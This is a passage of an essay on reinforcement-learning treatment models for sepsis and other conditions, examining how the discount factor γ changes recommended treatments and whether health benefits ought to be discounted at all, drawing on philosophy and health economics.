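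The ethical case for adding a penalty for death to a short-term reward is stronger than the experimental case. The sedation study offers some experimental support, but only on a measure that also favors the joint policy on pain. The reward learned from notes showed an advantage in organ support in both Boston and Amsterdam, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one hospital's data. However, both analyses have the same weakness with low-dose policies.

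A fairer comparison would score every policy on undiscounted survival, report the effective sample size, and include deliberately poor policies as controls, such as treating at random or always recommending the lowest doses. The lowest-dose policy would show how much of a result comes from recommending less treatment.

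## How is sensitivity to the discount factor checked?

Most studies that compare rewards train every policy at γ = 0.99. To check sensitivity to the discount factor, a designer instead keeps the reward fixed and retrains the model at several values of γ to see which patients would get a different treatment. Complete checks like this are very rare in clinical work, but researchers have tried most of the parts separately.

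### A full check in six steps

1. Express γ per hour or per day. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model for treating high blood pressure with a γ of 0.97, which looks like steeper discounting than 0.99. But that model makes one decision a year, so a benefit takes 23 years to lose half its weight, compared with 11.5 days at γ = 0.99 and four-hour steps. Converting γ rules out mistaking a change in step length for a change in discounting.
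2. Retrain the model at several values of γ, including 1, with several random seeds for each. A seed sets the starting weights of a neural network and the order of the training examples. If policies with the same γ differ as much as policies with different γ, chance may explain the differences.
3. Score all policies on one scale that does not depend on γ, such as undiscounted survival among patients kept out of the training. Otherwise a policy can score higher only because its own γ shrinks rewards less.
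4. Compare the recommendations state by state, and count the patients in each state. Averages can hide a change, because more fluid for one group may cancel out less fluid for another.
5. Narrow down the γ at which each recommendation switches. This catches switches between two values on the grid and shows how close the chosen γ is to a different treatment.
6. Show clinicians the records of patients whose recommendation switches, without revealing which treatment belongs to which γ. They may notice that a treatment is dangerous or that the data omit something important about the patient.

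Equally spaced values of γ make a poor grid, because going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the effective horizon while going from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes it. With four-hour steps, γ values of 0.891, 0.962, 0.989 and 0.996 halve a reward's weight after 1, 3, 10 and 30 days, respectively. Adding γ = 1 gives five values, and training each with five random seeds takes 25 runs.

*Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) proposes a way to move a policy from one γ to another without retraining. Its example is a patient with type 2 diabetes who wants tighter glucose control before an important event. This could make it practical to test a finer grid of γ values, but the best treatment changes abruptly at certain values, so the designer should still retrain the model near each of them.

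An invented example with 1,000 patients in three states shows why the fourth step matters. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Patients in each state can receive a faster treatment, whose outcome comes after 3 four-hour time steps, or a slower one, whose outcome comes after 18.

| Patients | Survival, faster treatment | Survival, slower treatment | Model prefers the slower treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
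| 800 | 90% | 85% | never |
| 160 | 75% | 80% | above γ = 0.996 |
| 40 | 40% | 60% | above γ = 0.973 |

At γ = 0.95, everyone gets the faster treatment and 856 patients survive. At γ = 0.99, the 40 sickest patients switch and 864 survive. At γ = 1, the 160 patients in the middle row also switch and 872 survive. Raising γ from 0.99 to 1 increases overall survival by only 0.8 percentage points, but increases it by 5 points among those 160 patients.

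*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) gives the doctor a range of treatments with comparable value instead of a single dose, and separates them from treatments that the analysis rejects or that never occur in the data. When a change in γ changes the recommended treatment, a switch within this range matters less than a switch to a treatment that the analysis rejected at the previous γ.

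### Keeping the yardstick fixed

Rescaling the scores of policies trained with different discount factors does not replace evaluating them all on the same measure. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026), a study from outside medicine, trained policies at several values of γ and multiplied each estimated value by 1 − γ to make the results comparable. This works reasonably well for a steady stream of rewards, because its discounted sum is proportional to 1/(1 − γ).

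Multiplying returns by 1 − γ does not make them comparable across discount factors with a single survival reward. A reward of 100 that arrives after 18 steps is worth 83 at γ = 0.99 and 15 at γ = 0.9. Multiplying by 1 − γ changes these to 0.83 and 1.5, so the lower γ appears almost twice as good even though the same patients survive.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a better approach for simulated patients by measuring safety over the same length of physical time for every policy, however often the policy intervenes. For hospital records, the closest equivalent is survival to a fixed day, such as day 90, with γ = 1.

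The designer also needs one set of patients for choosing a policy and another for reporting its score. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained 200 versions of an insulin model and chose the one that scored best on their internal test patients. Its estimated return was 1.29 points above the doctors' on those patients, but 0.39 points above in records from other hospitals. Differences between the hospitals may explain some of the drop, but the best of 200 scores is also likely to be partly luck. Luck can also inflate the best of 25 scores in a sweep of γ.

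The sixth step can follow the same study, in which two senior intensive care doctors rated insulin doses for 20 patients on safety, effectiveness and acceptability, without knowing whether a dose came from the model or from one of eight clinicians. To check γ, doctors could rate the doses from two values of γ in the same way. They can spot an implausible dose, but they cannot tell from a patient's record which of two reasonable doses would save more patients.

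### One best policy for every γ close to 1

In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell proved that every finite model has a Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that stays best for every γ above some threshold below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline the proof. For a policy π with transition probabilities $P_\pi$ and expected rewards $r_\pi$, the Bellman equation gives the values of all states at once:

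$$v_\gamma^\pi = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$$

Solving this system makes each value a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is zero either everywhere or at only finitely many values of γ. Two policies can therefore change order only finitely many times. Since the model has finitely many policies and states, the last change of order must occur at some γ below 1, and the policy that is best just above that γ remains best for all larger values below 1.

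*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the values of γ from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. A sweep of γ is an attempt to find the borders of these segments.

A coarse grid of discount factors can miss points where the recommended treatment changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any even number of chosen discount factors, there is a problem in which the ranking of two treatments reverses at exactly those values. One treatment earns 1 immediately, and the other earns a series of gains and losses $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, chosen so that $\sum_t r_t\gamma^t$ equals 1 at every chosen γ. So even if the recommended treatment is the same at 0.95 and 0.99, it could be different at 0.97.

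With survival rewards, the ranking of two treatments usually switches fewer times as the discount factor varies. For records of finite length, by Descartes' rule of signs, the ranking can switch at most as many times as the difference between the treatments' expected rewards changes sign from one step to the next. If the faster treatment has the higher expected reward at step 3 and the slower one does at step 18, the sign changes once, so the ranking switches at most once. With rewards for SOFA and lactate at every step, the sign may change many times, so the grid of discount factors has to be finer.

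If the model has a table of transition probabilities, the designer doesn't need a grid to find the values of γ at which the best policy changes. A policy is best at a given γ if no change of treatment in a single state would improve it. With 750 states and 25 treatments, there are 750 × 24 = 18,000 such changes to track as γ varies, and the best policy switches when one of them becomes an improvement. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of comparison, between policies that differ in only one state, to tighten the known bounds on Blackwell's threshold.

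### How close to 1 is close enough?

The theorem says that the threshold exists, but not that 0.99 or 0.999 lies above it. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that it is always below

$$1-\frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2|S|-1, \qquad L = 2\,|S|\,r_\infty\,(2m)^{2|S|}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $m$ is a common denominator of all transition probabilities and rewards, and $r_\infty$ is the largest numerator among the rewards. For a model like the AI Clinician, with 750 patient states and two outcomes, this limit is 0.999... with more than a million nines. It covers the worst case, and the actual threshold can be far lower, as with the 0.996 in the example of three patient states.

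However, the threshold can be high. Allamigeon and colleagues cite models with $n$ states in which 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is of the order of $2^{n/3}$, so the threshold γ is roughly 0.999 for 30 states and 0.999999 for 60. These examples are constructed, but they show that a designer can't assume γ is high enough just because it is close to 1.

Hospital records have limited length, so the designer can avoid the problem by including γ = 1 in the grid. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when every record has a limited length, a Blackwell-optimal policy (one that is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1) is also optimal without discounting. A policy that is optimal without discounting may not be Blackwell-optimal, because treatments with equal survival tie at γ = 1, while a γ just below 1 ranks them by speed. Above the threshold,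 discounting therefore only breaks ties and never reduces survival in the model.

All of this applies to the exact best policy in a fixed model. A neural network trained on a few thousand patients may change its recommendations between γ = 0.999 and γ = 1 because of estimation errors, so the check still needs to be run with several random seeds.

### Published sweeps of γ

Few clinical studies report what happens when γ changes. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested a γ of 0.95 for starting vasopressin, and their test is among the more informative because they reported an association with mortality as well as the policy's score.

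*Applications of machine learning in decision analysis for dose management for dofetilide* describes a model that recommends whether to keep or lower the dose of a drug for irregular heart rhythms. Its recommendations differed from the doctors' decisions in 16 of 410 test cases, and changing γ and the learning rate did not change how often they agreed. Grouping the patients differently mattered far more, as the model matched the doctors in only 98 cases with four groups instead of eight. This is reassuring about γ, but agreement with past decisions does not measure whether patients did well.

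*Diagnostic Policies Optimization for Chronic Diseases Based on POMDP Model* also varies the discount factor, along with the accuracy of screening tests and the yearly loss of health in each stage of disease. The best policy was particularly sensitive to the loss of health. Models of this type come from health economics, where tests of the discount rate are more familiar. For example, *System-wide investments generate health and enhance HIV, TB and malaria control* reports its results with future health discounted at 0%, 3% and 5% a year.

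### Two years of daily prompts

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, tested a much wider range of γ in a simulation. An app recommends at most one activity a day for 730 days, and the patient may or may not follow the advice. The simulation tracks the patient's capacity to engage:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b^\top u_t + c^\top d_t + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the patient's capacity on day $t$, $u_t$ is the recommendation, $d_t$ is what the patient does, and $w_t$ is random variation. $a$ sets how much capacity carries over to the next day, $b$ sets the burden of being asked, and $c$ sets the effect of following the advice. A patient with more capacity is more likely to comply.

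Pulick and colleagues generated 100 synthetic patients from data on 16 office workers who had received prompts for up to four weeks to stand or walk. They added a motivating activity that earns no reward itself but can raise the patient's capacity. They set γ at 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98 per day, for effective horizons of 1 to 50 days, and ran several algorithms 25 times on each patient.

At low γ, an algorithm that considers only the immediate reward did well. As γ rose, the proposed algorithm, which plans ahead, did clearly better. The design makes this expected, because the motivating activity is never worth recommending at γ = 0 but can be at higher values, through its effect on the patient's later compliance.

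Pulick and colleagues compared algorithms but did not compare the treatments that different values of γ produce. They scored each algorithm by its regret, the value it loses compared with the best policy for the same patient at the same γ. Because this benchmark changes with γ, the results can't show which γ would make patients most active over the two years. Counting completed activities over all 730 days would show this. Pulick and colleagues call γ a clinical decision that depends on the condition, which makes comparing the resulting recommendations more useful to a clinician.

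### Short-term and long-term rewards in sepsis

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, ran an early sensitivity analysis of a sepsis model. Using data from the first 72 hours of intensive care for 7,956 patients in the Boston database, they trained a neural network to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They varied the reward, the length of the time step, the information about past treatment, the network that summarized each patient's history, and the random seed.

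Their analysis changed the horizon of the reward, not γ, and the article does not report which γ they used. The short-term reward was the hourly fall in the predicted log-odds of death within 30 days, as in Peng and colleagues' model. The long-term reward came at the end and depended on survival for a year and on the final SOFA score. In an earlier version of the article, Lu and colleagues give its formula:

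$$U = \begin{cases}\log\!\left(1+\dfrac{24-Y}{C}\right) & \text{if the patient survives a year}\\[2ex] \log\!\left(1+\dfrac{H}{8760}\right) & \text{if the patient dies after } H \text{ hours}\end{cases}$$

$Y$ is the SOFA score at the end of the stay, 24 is the worst possible score, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and $C$ is a constant that the team varied.

With the long-term reward, the model recommended high fluid doses more often for every value of $C$. At $C = 100$, it chose the highest dose 40% of the time, compared with about 13% for the short-term reward and 10% for the doctors. The recommendations also varied more between seeds.

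The formula may explain some of this. At $C = 100$, a patient who survives the year with a final SOFA score of 4 earns a reward of log 1.20, while one who dies after six months earns log 1.50, even though Lu and colleagues write that a large $C$ makes survival time all that matters. Any patient who dies after day 73 earns more than this survivor. The 1 in the formula's first line may be a misprint, since replacing it with a 2 would fix the problem. If the team trained the model with the formula as printed, the 40% is weak evidence about the effect of valuing long-term survival.

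Lu and colleagues trained five versions of each model and kept one, but they also chose it differently for the two kinds of reward. They used off-policy evaluation for the short-term reward. This was not feasible for the long-term reward, so they relied on the network's own value estimates, which can lead to keeping a version that overestimates the value of its treatments.

The short-term reward may also cover a longer period than its name suggests, because it is a plain difference between scores, and γ sets how much the end of the record counts in the total. Retraining with this reward at several values of γ would have tested the effect of the horizon without changing the goal.

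### Step length, seeds and past treatment

Lu and colleagues also compared one-hour with four-hour steps. According to the article, four-hour steps made the model recommend a vasopressor 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often. The tables in the earlier version show a smaller change for vasopressors, from 60% to 71% of steps. The share of steps in which doctors gave a vasopressor also rose, from 16% to 26%, because a longer step is more likely to contain a dose. Much of the apparent increase in the model's vasopressor recommendations could therefore come from counting over longer steps.

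With all other settings equal, the share of steps without a vasopressor ranged from 27% to 48% across five random seeds, although the policies' estimated values were similar. A researcher who sweeps γ with one seed per value could easily mistake a difference this large for an effect of discounting.

The study's clearest advice is to include earlier doses in the patient's state. Without them, the model recommended a vasopressor at every step, and the average recommended dose rose 1.6 to 1.8 times. A patient who has already received a lot of fluid or vasopressor is less likely to benefit from more, and a model cannot learn this without data on earlier doses.

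Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same under many settings and having experts examine those. For γ, this would mean separating patients whose recommended treatment stays the same across the grid of values from those whose recommendation changes. The stable recommendations are better candidates for a trial, while the others require a decision about how heavily to discount later outcomes.

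### Inspecting simulated patients

A sweep of discount factors shows which recommendations change, but not whether the model's predictions about a patient make sense. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to check these predictions in models that can simulate what happens next. The researchers select patients for whom the policy recommends unusually aggressive treatment or predicts a surprisingly good outcome. They simulate several courses of illness for each patient and work with a clinician to compare them with the medical record.

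Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions and records of up to 20 four-hour steps. One patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state about 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor. She left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor in two of five simulations.

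The recommendation rested on six patients, all of whom survived. Of the 161 who received the common treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. If both treatments had a true survival rate of 92%, all six patients would still survive 60% of the time. Such small samples were common. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, doctors had chosen it an average of 6.4 times per state. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100.

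The second patient died of lung disease caused by cancer and pneumonia. All five simulations ended with the patient surviving to 90 days, although neither fluid nor a vasopressor could have treated the tumor. Two of the simulations reached that outcome within the first four hours.

Ji and colleagues traced the early endings mainly to how the code cuts off the data. It ends each record after 20 steps and attaches the 90-day outcome there, so a patient who is still in intensive care appears to leave then. Because the model does not account for time already spent in intensive care, it spreads these false departures over earlier steps, which gives a critically ill patient some chance of leaving almost immediately.

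Discounting did not cause this bias. Simulated records also ended too early when the model followed the doctors' own treatment choices, and γ is not used to estimate those choices or the transition probabilities. But discounting may have led the policy to exploit the bias. At γ = 0.99, survival after one step is worth 19% more than survival after 18 steps, which raises the value of treatments that seem to lead to immediate discharge.

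Consistent with this explanation, 52.8% of the learned policy's simulations that ended in discharge and survival had the patient still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Ji and colleagues point to the four-hour steps and the cut-off records as likely causes, and did not test whether γ contributes. Retraining at γ = 1 with the same transition probabilities would show how much of the difference is due to discounting.

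### When the check cannot settle the matter

Off-policy estimates are often too noisy to show which γ saves more patients. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) learned sepsis policies at γ = 0.99, evaluated them at γ = 1, and considered only those with an effective sample size of at least 200. At a survival rate of 87%, an effective sample size of 200 gives a 95% interval of about ±4.7 percentage points. In the example with 1,000 patients, γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 differ by 0.8 points, and narrowing the interval to ±0.8 points would take an effective sample size of about 6,800.

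Comparing two policies on the same records removes some of this noise, since they recommend the same treatment for most patients. But the evidence about patients whose recommended treatment changes comes only from their own records, and there may be few such patients. A designer can usually establish that γ changes a treatment, but often can't tell from the records which treatment is better. The check should then list the patients for whom this is unresolved.

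Recommendations that stay the same at every γ can also be wrong. An algorithm that considers only treatments doctors often gave may have only one option in many states, so it recommends that option at every γ. The false discharges in the rebuilt AI Clinician would also remain in the model at every γ. A sweep may not reveal a mistaken reward either. For example, a model rewarded only for bringing blood sugar close to normal could recommend tight control at both γ = 0 and γ = 1, even though tight control raised mortality in the NICE-SUGAR trial.

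## Should a health benefit count for less because it comes later?

Testing a range of discount factors can show that a patient's treatment depends on γ, but choosing one requires a separate justification. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* sets γ at 0.97 per year in its blood pressure model to reflect a preference for immediate over delayed health benefits. Hospital records cannot show whether this preference is right, because that depends on what patients want and on ethics.

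Four different claims can lie behind a γ below 1:

- Uncertainty: a later benefit is less likely to arrive, for example because the patient may die first.
- Return on resources: money or equipment saved today could produce more health later.
- Impatience: the patient would rather have the benefit sooner.
- Pure time preference: a later benefit matters less in itself, even if it is just as large and just as certain.

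### Which reasons apply within one hospital stay?

Uncertainty gives no reason to discount in a sepsis model, because the transition probabilities already include the risk of death.

The return on resources deserves more attention, because a patient who leaves intensive care a day earlier frees a bed, which may save somebody else. But discounting is a poor way to account for the bed, because the penalty for an extra day depends on the patient's chance of survival, even though every patient occupies a bed for that day. With rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death, four-hour steps and γ = 0.99, one more day lowers the value of a patient's survival by 5.9%. That is 5.9 percentage points for a patient who is sure to survive, 1.2 points for a patient with a 20% chance, and nothing for a patient who is sure to die. A fixed penalty per day would be the same for all three, and the hospital could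 raise it when the unit is full.

Patients may also want to leave intensive care soon because it is painful and frightening. This is a reason to count the bad days, since even a patient with no impatience would rather have three than seven.

Pure time preference does not fit a survival reward well either. The reward arrives when the record ends, but a patient who survives is alive the whole time. In the earlier example of a slower treatment with 80% survival and a faster one with 75%, survivors of both go on living for years. The slower treatment delays only the confirmation of survival and perhaps the discharge. So even a designer who believes that later benefits matter less has no reason to discount survival according to when the record ends.

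When designers average discounted returns over many records, they also give less weight to the survival of patients whose records end later. At γ = 0.99, a policy that saves nine patients whose records end after 24 hours scores 8.5, and a policy that saves ten whose records end after 72 hours scores 8.3.

### The case against pure time preference

The classic objection to discounting later benefits comes from the philosopher Sidgwick (1907), who wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". On this view, a person's good is made up of parts at different moments, and the date of a part does not affect how much it counts. Sidgwick allowed two reasons, separate from timing itself, for weighing moments differently. A present good may be more certain, and a week ten years from now may matter more than this week because the person will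 be better able to enjoy it.

Sidgwick then applied the same reasoning to different people. He argued that the value of a person's happiness cannot depend on when they live, so the interests of later generations count as much as our own, except that we are less sure how our actions will affect them.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey assumed no discounting of later enjoyments, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination, but also worked out the case with a discount rate. In an after-dinner talk a few years earlier, Ramsey had taken a different view: "I apply my perspective not merely to space but also to time" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*). It is unclear whether Ramsey had changed position by 1928.

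Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, reached Sidgwick's conclusion but gave different reasons for one person and for a society. For one person, pure time preference is irrational because it fails to treat all moments as equally parts of one life. Between people, it is unjust because those alive now use their position in time to favor themselves. A society is not one large person, so Rawls made a separate argument for the second case, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to. The present will seem less important from the future, just as the future may seem less important now, and neither perspective is better justified. People who might live at any time would therefore not agree to give nearer periods more weight.

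Derek Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the usual arguments for discounting are about something other than time. If later people will be richer, an extra dollar does them less good because of their wealth, not because of the delay. *Discounting the Future* (Broome, 1994) discusses Parfit's example of a factory that causes deformities in children born nearby. A deformity is just as bad for a child born in fifty years as for one born today.

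### Replies to the critics

For one person's choices, the most modest reply is that an earlier date is no reason to prefer a benefit, but not every preference needs a reason. Nobody has to justify preferring one flavor to another, and perhaps a patient may likewise prefer to benefit on Tuesday rather than Friday. The philosopher Ahmed notes that uncertainty cannot justify the preference here, since the question is about equally certain benefits.

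Another reply is that people change over time. Parfit himself thought that people might reasonably care less about a distant future in which they share few memories, aims and traits with their present selves. That could be a reason to discount benefits forty years away, but these ties hardly weaken over 72 hours.

Anyone who defends discounting between people has to explain why we may give less weight to a stranger who lives later. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers agree on a discount rate of zero partly because they overlook agent-relative reasons, which depend on a person's own ties to others. Parents may put their children ahead of strangers, and perhaps a generation may put its children ahead of remote descendants. Parfit had objected that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms.

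Broome cites a democratic reply from the economist Stephen Marglin, who held that a government should adopt its present citizens' preferences, including whatever concern they have for later generations. Rawls accepted that voters have the final say in practice, but not that this makes their decisions just, particularly since the people those decisions may harm cannot vote.

I think the case against pure time preference is too strong for designers of a treatment model to ignore, even if we accept the replies about a single life. A patient's permission to be impatient about their own health doesn't entitle a designer to be impatient on their behalf. The agent-relative argument also doesn't apply to two patients in the same unit, because a doctor has no closer tie to the one who recovers first.

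### More days before a later death

Discounting a penalty for death rewards delaying death. The extra days of life are often worth having, but valuing them doesn't require a time preference. A patient who dies on day 10 instead of day 3 has lived seven more days, and someone who weighs all moments equally would count every one of them.

The discount also overvalues the days gained by postponing death. With rewards of +100 and −100 and γ = 0.99, postponing a certain death by 60 hours is worth as much as a 7.0% chance of survival. Suppose a survivor would live ten more years at 80% of full quality, the equivalent of eight years in full health. Sixty hours, even in full health, are then worth only a 0.09% chance of survival, so the discount gives them about 80 times too much value. It also gives 60 hours unconscious on a ventilator the same credit as 60 hours awake with family. A designer who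 values the extra time can add a reward for each day lived, weighted by its quality, and set γ to 1.

### Discount rates in health economics

Health economists routinely give less weight to later health benefits. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year at half quality as 0.5. To compare treatments, they add up the QALYs and costs of each, discounting both more the later they occur.

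In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service, uses a standard discount rate of 3.5% a year for both costs and health effects. The usual American rate is 3% for both. It comes from the expert panel behind *Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine* (2016), the book cited for γ in the blood pressure model.

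NICE also allows a 1.5% rate in exceptional cases. Maloney and Afentou explain in *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* that this rate is meant to reflect the long-term benefits of potentially curative treatments. If a cure gives a patient forty years in full health, those years count as 21.4 QALYs at 3.5% and 29.9 at 1.5%. But committees rarely grant the lower rate. A parliamentary answer from the Department of Health and Social Care lists one appraisal in which they accepted it and another in which they accepted it in part. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, found no such case among the topics it examined for *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025).

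When NICE (2022) reviewed its methods, it reported evidence for lowering the standard discount rate to 1.5%, but the rate is still 3.5%. NICE explained discounting by impatience, people's general preference for having benefits sooner and spending money later. But the 3.5% figure comes from Treasury guidance for public projects of every kind, according to *Challenges for Economic Evaluation of Health Care Strategies to Contain Antimicrobial Resistance*.

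### Should health and money have the same rate?

Broome explains why economists discount by starting with goods such as timber. Trees left standing this year yield more timber next year, so timber for delivery next year costs less today than timber for delivery now. The same is true of most goods an economy produces, and their prices justify discounting them. This justification doesn't extend to well-being, so an economist can consistently discount timber while giving future well-being its full weight. Health is harder to classify because it is a part of well-being that money can buy.

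Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, gave the best-known argument for discounting costs and health at the same rate. Suppose a health service can spend $1 million on a program that yields 100 QALYs this year. If it invests the money at 3.5% instead, it will have $1,035,000 next year, enough for 103.5 QALYs at the same prices. Discounted at 3.5%, the cost is $1 million either way. If the analyst discounts costs but not health, waiting looks better every year, so the program never starts. Discounting the QALYs at 3.5% as well turns the 103.5 back into 100 and removes the advantage of waiting.

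The argument assumes that the cost of producing health does not rise too quickly. Broome suggests that it could also fail because a society tends to save first the people who have most to gain, such as a twenty-year-old with a long life ahead. As it saves more lives, the additional ones bring smaller gains, and at some point the lower price of saving lives later no longer makes up for this. Markets do not guarantee that we have reached that point, however, so Broome concludes that analysts have to look directly at how much well-being a life saved at each date would add, and should not discount later lives if the amount is the same.

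*Discounting for health effects in cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis* (2001) rejects using the paradox to choose a discount rate. It argues that a lower rate for health than for costs is valid if the value of health grows over time. For example, if the value society places on a QALY rises by 2% a year and costs are discounted at 3.5%, QALYs should be discounted at about 1.5%.

Even if Keeler and Cretin are right about budgets, their argument does not support a γ below 1 in a sepsis model. It applies to a service that can save its money and treat other people later, but a patient in septic shock cannot wait. The argument is also about whether to discount health effects at the same rate as costs, and a reward for survival alone includes no costs.

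### A treatment model that maximizes QALYs

In the blood pressure model, γ is a deliberate preference. The simulated patients represent 16.7 million Americans aged 50 to 54 with no earlier heart attack or stroke. Each year, the model chooses among 21 intensities of treatment, from no drugs to five at full dose. The yearly reward, which continues until death, is the quality of the patient's health that year, minus 0.001 for each drug at half dose and 0.002 for each at full dose to allow for the burden of taking it.

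Timing matters here because the burden of the drugs comes now and the strokes they prevent would come years later. At γ = 0.97, a benefit 20 years away is weighted by 0.54. A year on one full-dose drug is then worthwhile only if it saves at least 0.0037 QALYs, compared with 0.002 without discounting. This discount is in addition to the risk of dying in the meantime.

The choice of 0.97 is still open to question. The American panel's rate is for analysts who compare programs on behalf of society and include costs. The model leaves out costs and chooses treatment for one patient at a time, so the relevant preference seems to be that patient's own. The designers tested how their results depend on several technical settings but not on γ.

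The reported totals do not look discounted either. The article reports 32.35 discounted QALYs for the healthiest patient in the low-risk group. With γ = 0.97, an endless life in full health is worth only 33.3 discounted QALYs, and a patient aged at least 50 would need about 116 more years in full health to reach 32.35. Another 32 years in full health would give a discounted total of about 21. The reported figures are plausible only as undiscounted QALYs, so it is unclear how much the stated preference shaped the treatments.

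### 0.99 every four hours is not a social discount rate

The AI Clinician applies its γ of 0.99 every four hours, or 2,190 times a year. The table compares this discounting with the yearly rates above.

| Discounting | γ per four-hour step | Weight after 72 hours | Weight after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, exceptional rate (1.5% a year) | 0.999993 | 0.9999 | 0.985 |
| Blood pressure model (γ = 0.97 a year) | 0.999986 | 0.9997 | 0.970 |
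| NICE, standard rate (3.5% a year) | 0.999984 | 0.9997 | 0.966 |
| AI Clinician (γ = 0.99 every four hours) | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.0000000003 |

After a year, a benefit would keep about 3 ten-billionths of its weight. If the model received a reward for every four hours a patient lived, 99.6% of the value of an endless life would lie in the first 90 days, and twenty more years of life would be worth almost the same as one more year. Nobody values survival this way. The AI Clinician avoids these results only because all its rewards arrive within 72 hours.

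At NICE's standard rate, discounting would hardly affect a hospital stay. If one treatment has 75% survival and another's outcome arrives 60 hours later, the later one would need 75.02% survival to match it. At γ = 0.99, with rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death, it would need 87.2%. A designer who wants to discount health as economists do can therefore set γ to 1 for sepsis with almost no loss of accuracy.

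### How patients discount their own health

If γ is meant to express patients' impatience, surveys are a natural source for its value. For *Discounting health and money* (2018), Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues interviewed 505 people aged 30 to 50 in the Paris region. Participants imagined 20 years with mild but constant back pain, and a treatment that would restore full health for part of that time. They chose between having the healthy years first and having them last, and the interviewers adjusted the lengths until both options seemed equally good. A person with no time preference would find the first 10 years in good health as attractive as the last 10, while a person who discounts at 2.2% a year would find the first 8.9 as attractive as the last 11.1.

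The median annual rate was 2.2% for health and 6.5% for money. The method doesn't depend on how bad a person finds the back pain, which can distort other estimates. Typical rates for health in the literature are somewhat higher, between 3% and 6% according to the review of antimicrobial resistance. All of these rates are far below 1% every four hours. Attema and colleagues assigned rates above 69% a year to participants who always wanted the healthy years first, but even 69% a year corresponds to a γ of 0.9998 per four-hour step.

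In *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y with time trade-off*, the median respondent hardly discounted health at all, and a considerable number gave later health more weight than earlier health. Dread may be one reason, since a person who expects an illness may want to get it over with. A γ between 0 and 1 cannot represent a preference for later health.

These surveys cover years of mostly hypothetical illness, so they are weak evidence about a few days in intensive care. Answers also depend on the question. The review *Intertemporal Decision‐Making in Health Behaviours* reports different discount rates for gains and losses and for different kinds of health decision, and lower rates for larger gains. If that last pattern extends to survival, one of the largest possible gains, people probably discount it very little.

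A person's preference may also change as the moment of choice approaches. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked women about anesthesia before, during and after childbirth. Before labor they tended to prefer to avoid it, during active labor they tended to want it, and a month after the birth they again preferred to avoid it. Learning how painful labor is could explain the first change, but it doesn't easily explain why their preference changed back.

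A constant γ cannot produce such a reversal. Suppose a woman values pain relief from a drug at 6 and the benefits of avoiding the drug, which come an hour later, at 10. With a constant γ per hour, she compares 6 with 10γ whether she decides a month ahead or on the day. With the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in hours, avoiding the drug looks better a month ahead (10/722 against 6/721). When relief is available at once, it is worth 6 and avoiding the drug is worth 10/2 = 5, so she takes the drug.

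Researchers still disagree about how common this pattern is. *Good things come to those who wait* (Lipman and Attema, 2020) describes decreasing impatience for health gains and losses in a study of 98 people, whereas a constant rate fitted the Paris data better than any of the hyperbolic curves. If a patient's preference does reverse, no single γ can represent both the choice made in advance and the choice made in pain.

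## Who should decide what the reward counts?

Surveys can show how some people weigh health now against health later, but somebody still has to decide whose answers go into the reward. The same is true of every other number in it, such as the penalty for death or the points for a lower SOFA score. The argument that designing a reward means choosing values has three steps:

1. A model that recommends one treatment over another has to compare their results. If one saves more patients and the other leaves survivors in better health, the comparison needs a rate of exchange between the two.
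2. Hospital records show what happened to patients after each treatment, but not how good or bad it was for them.
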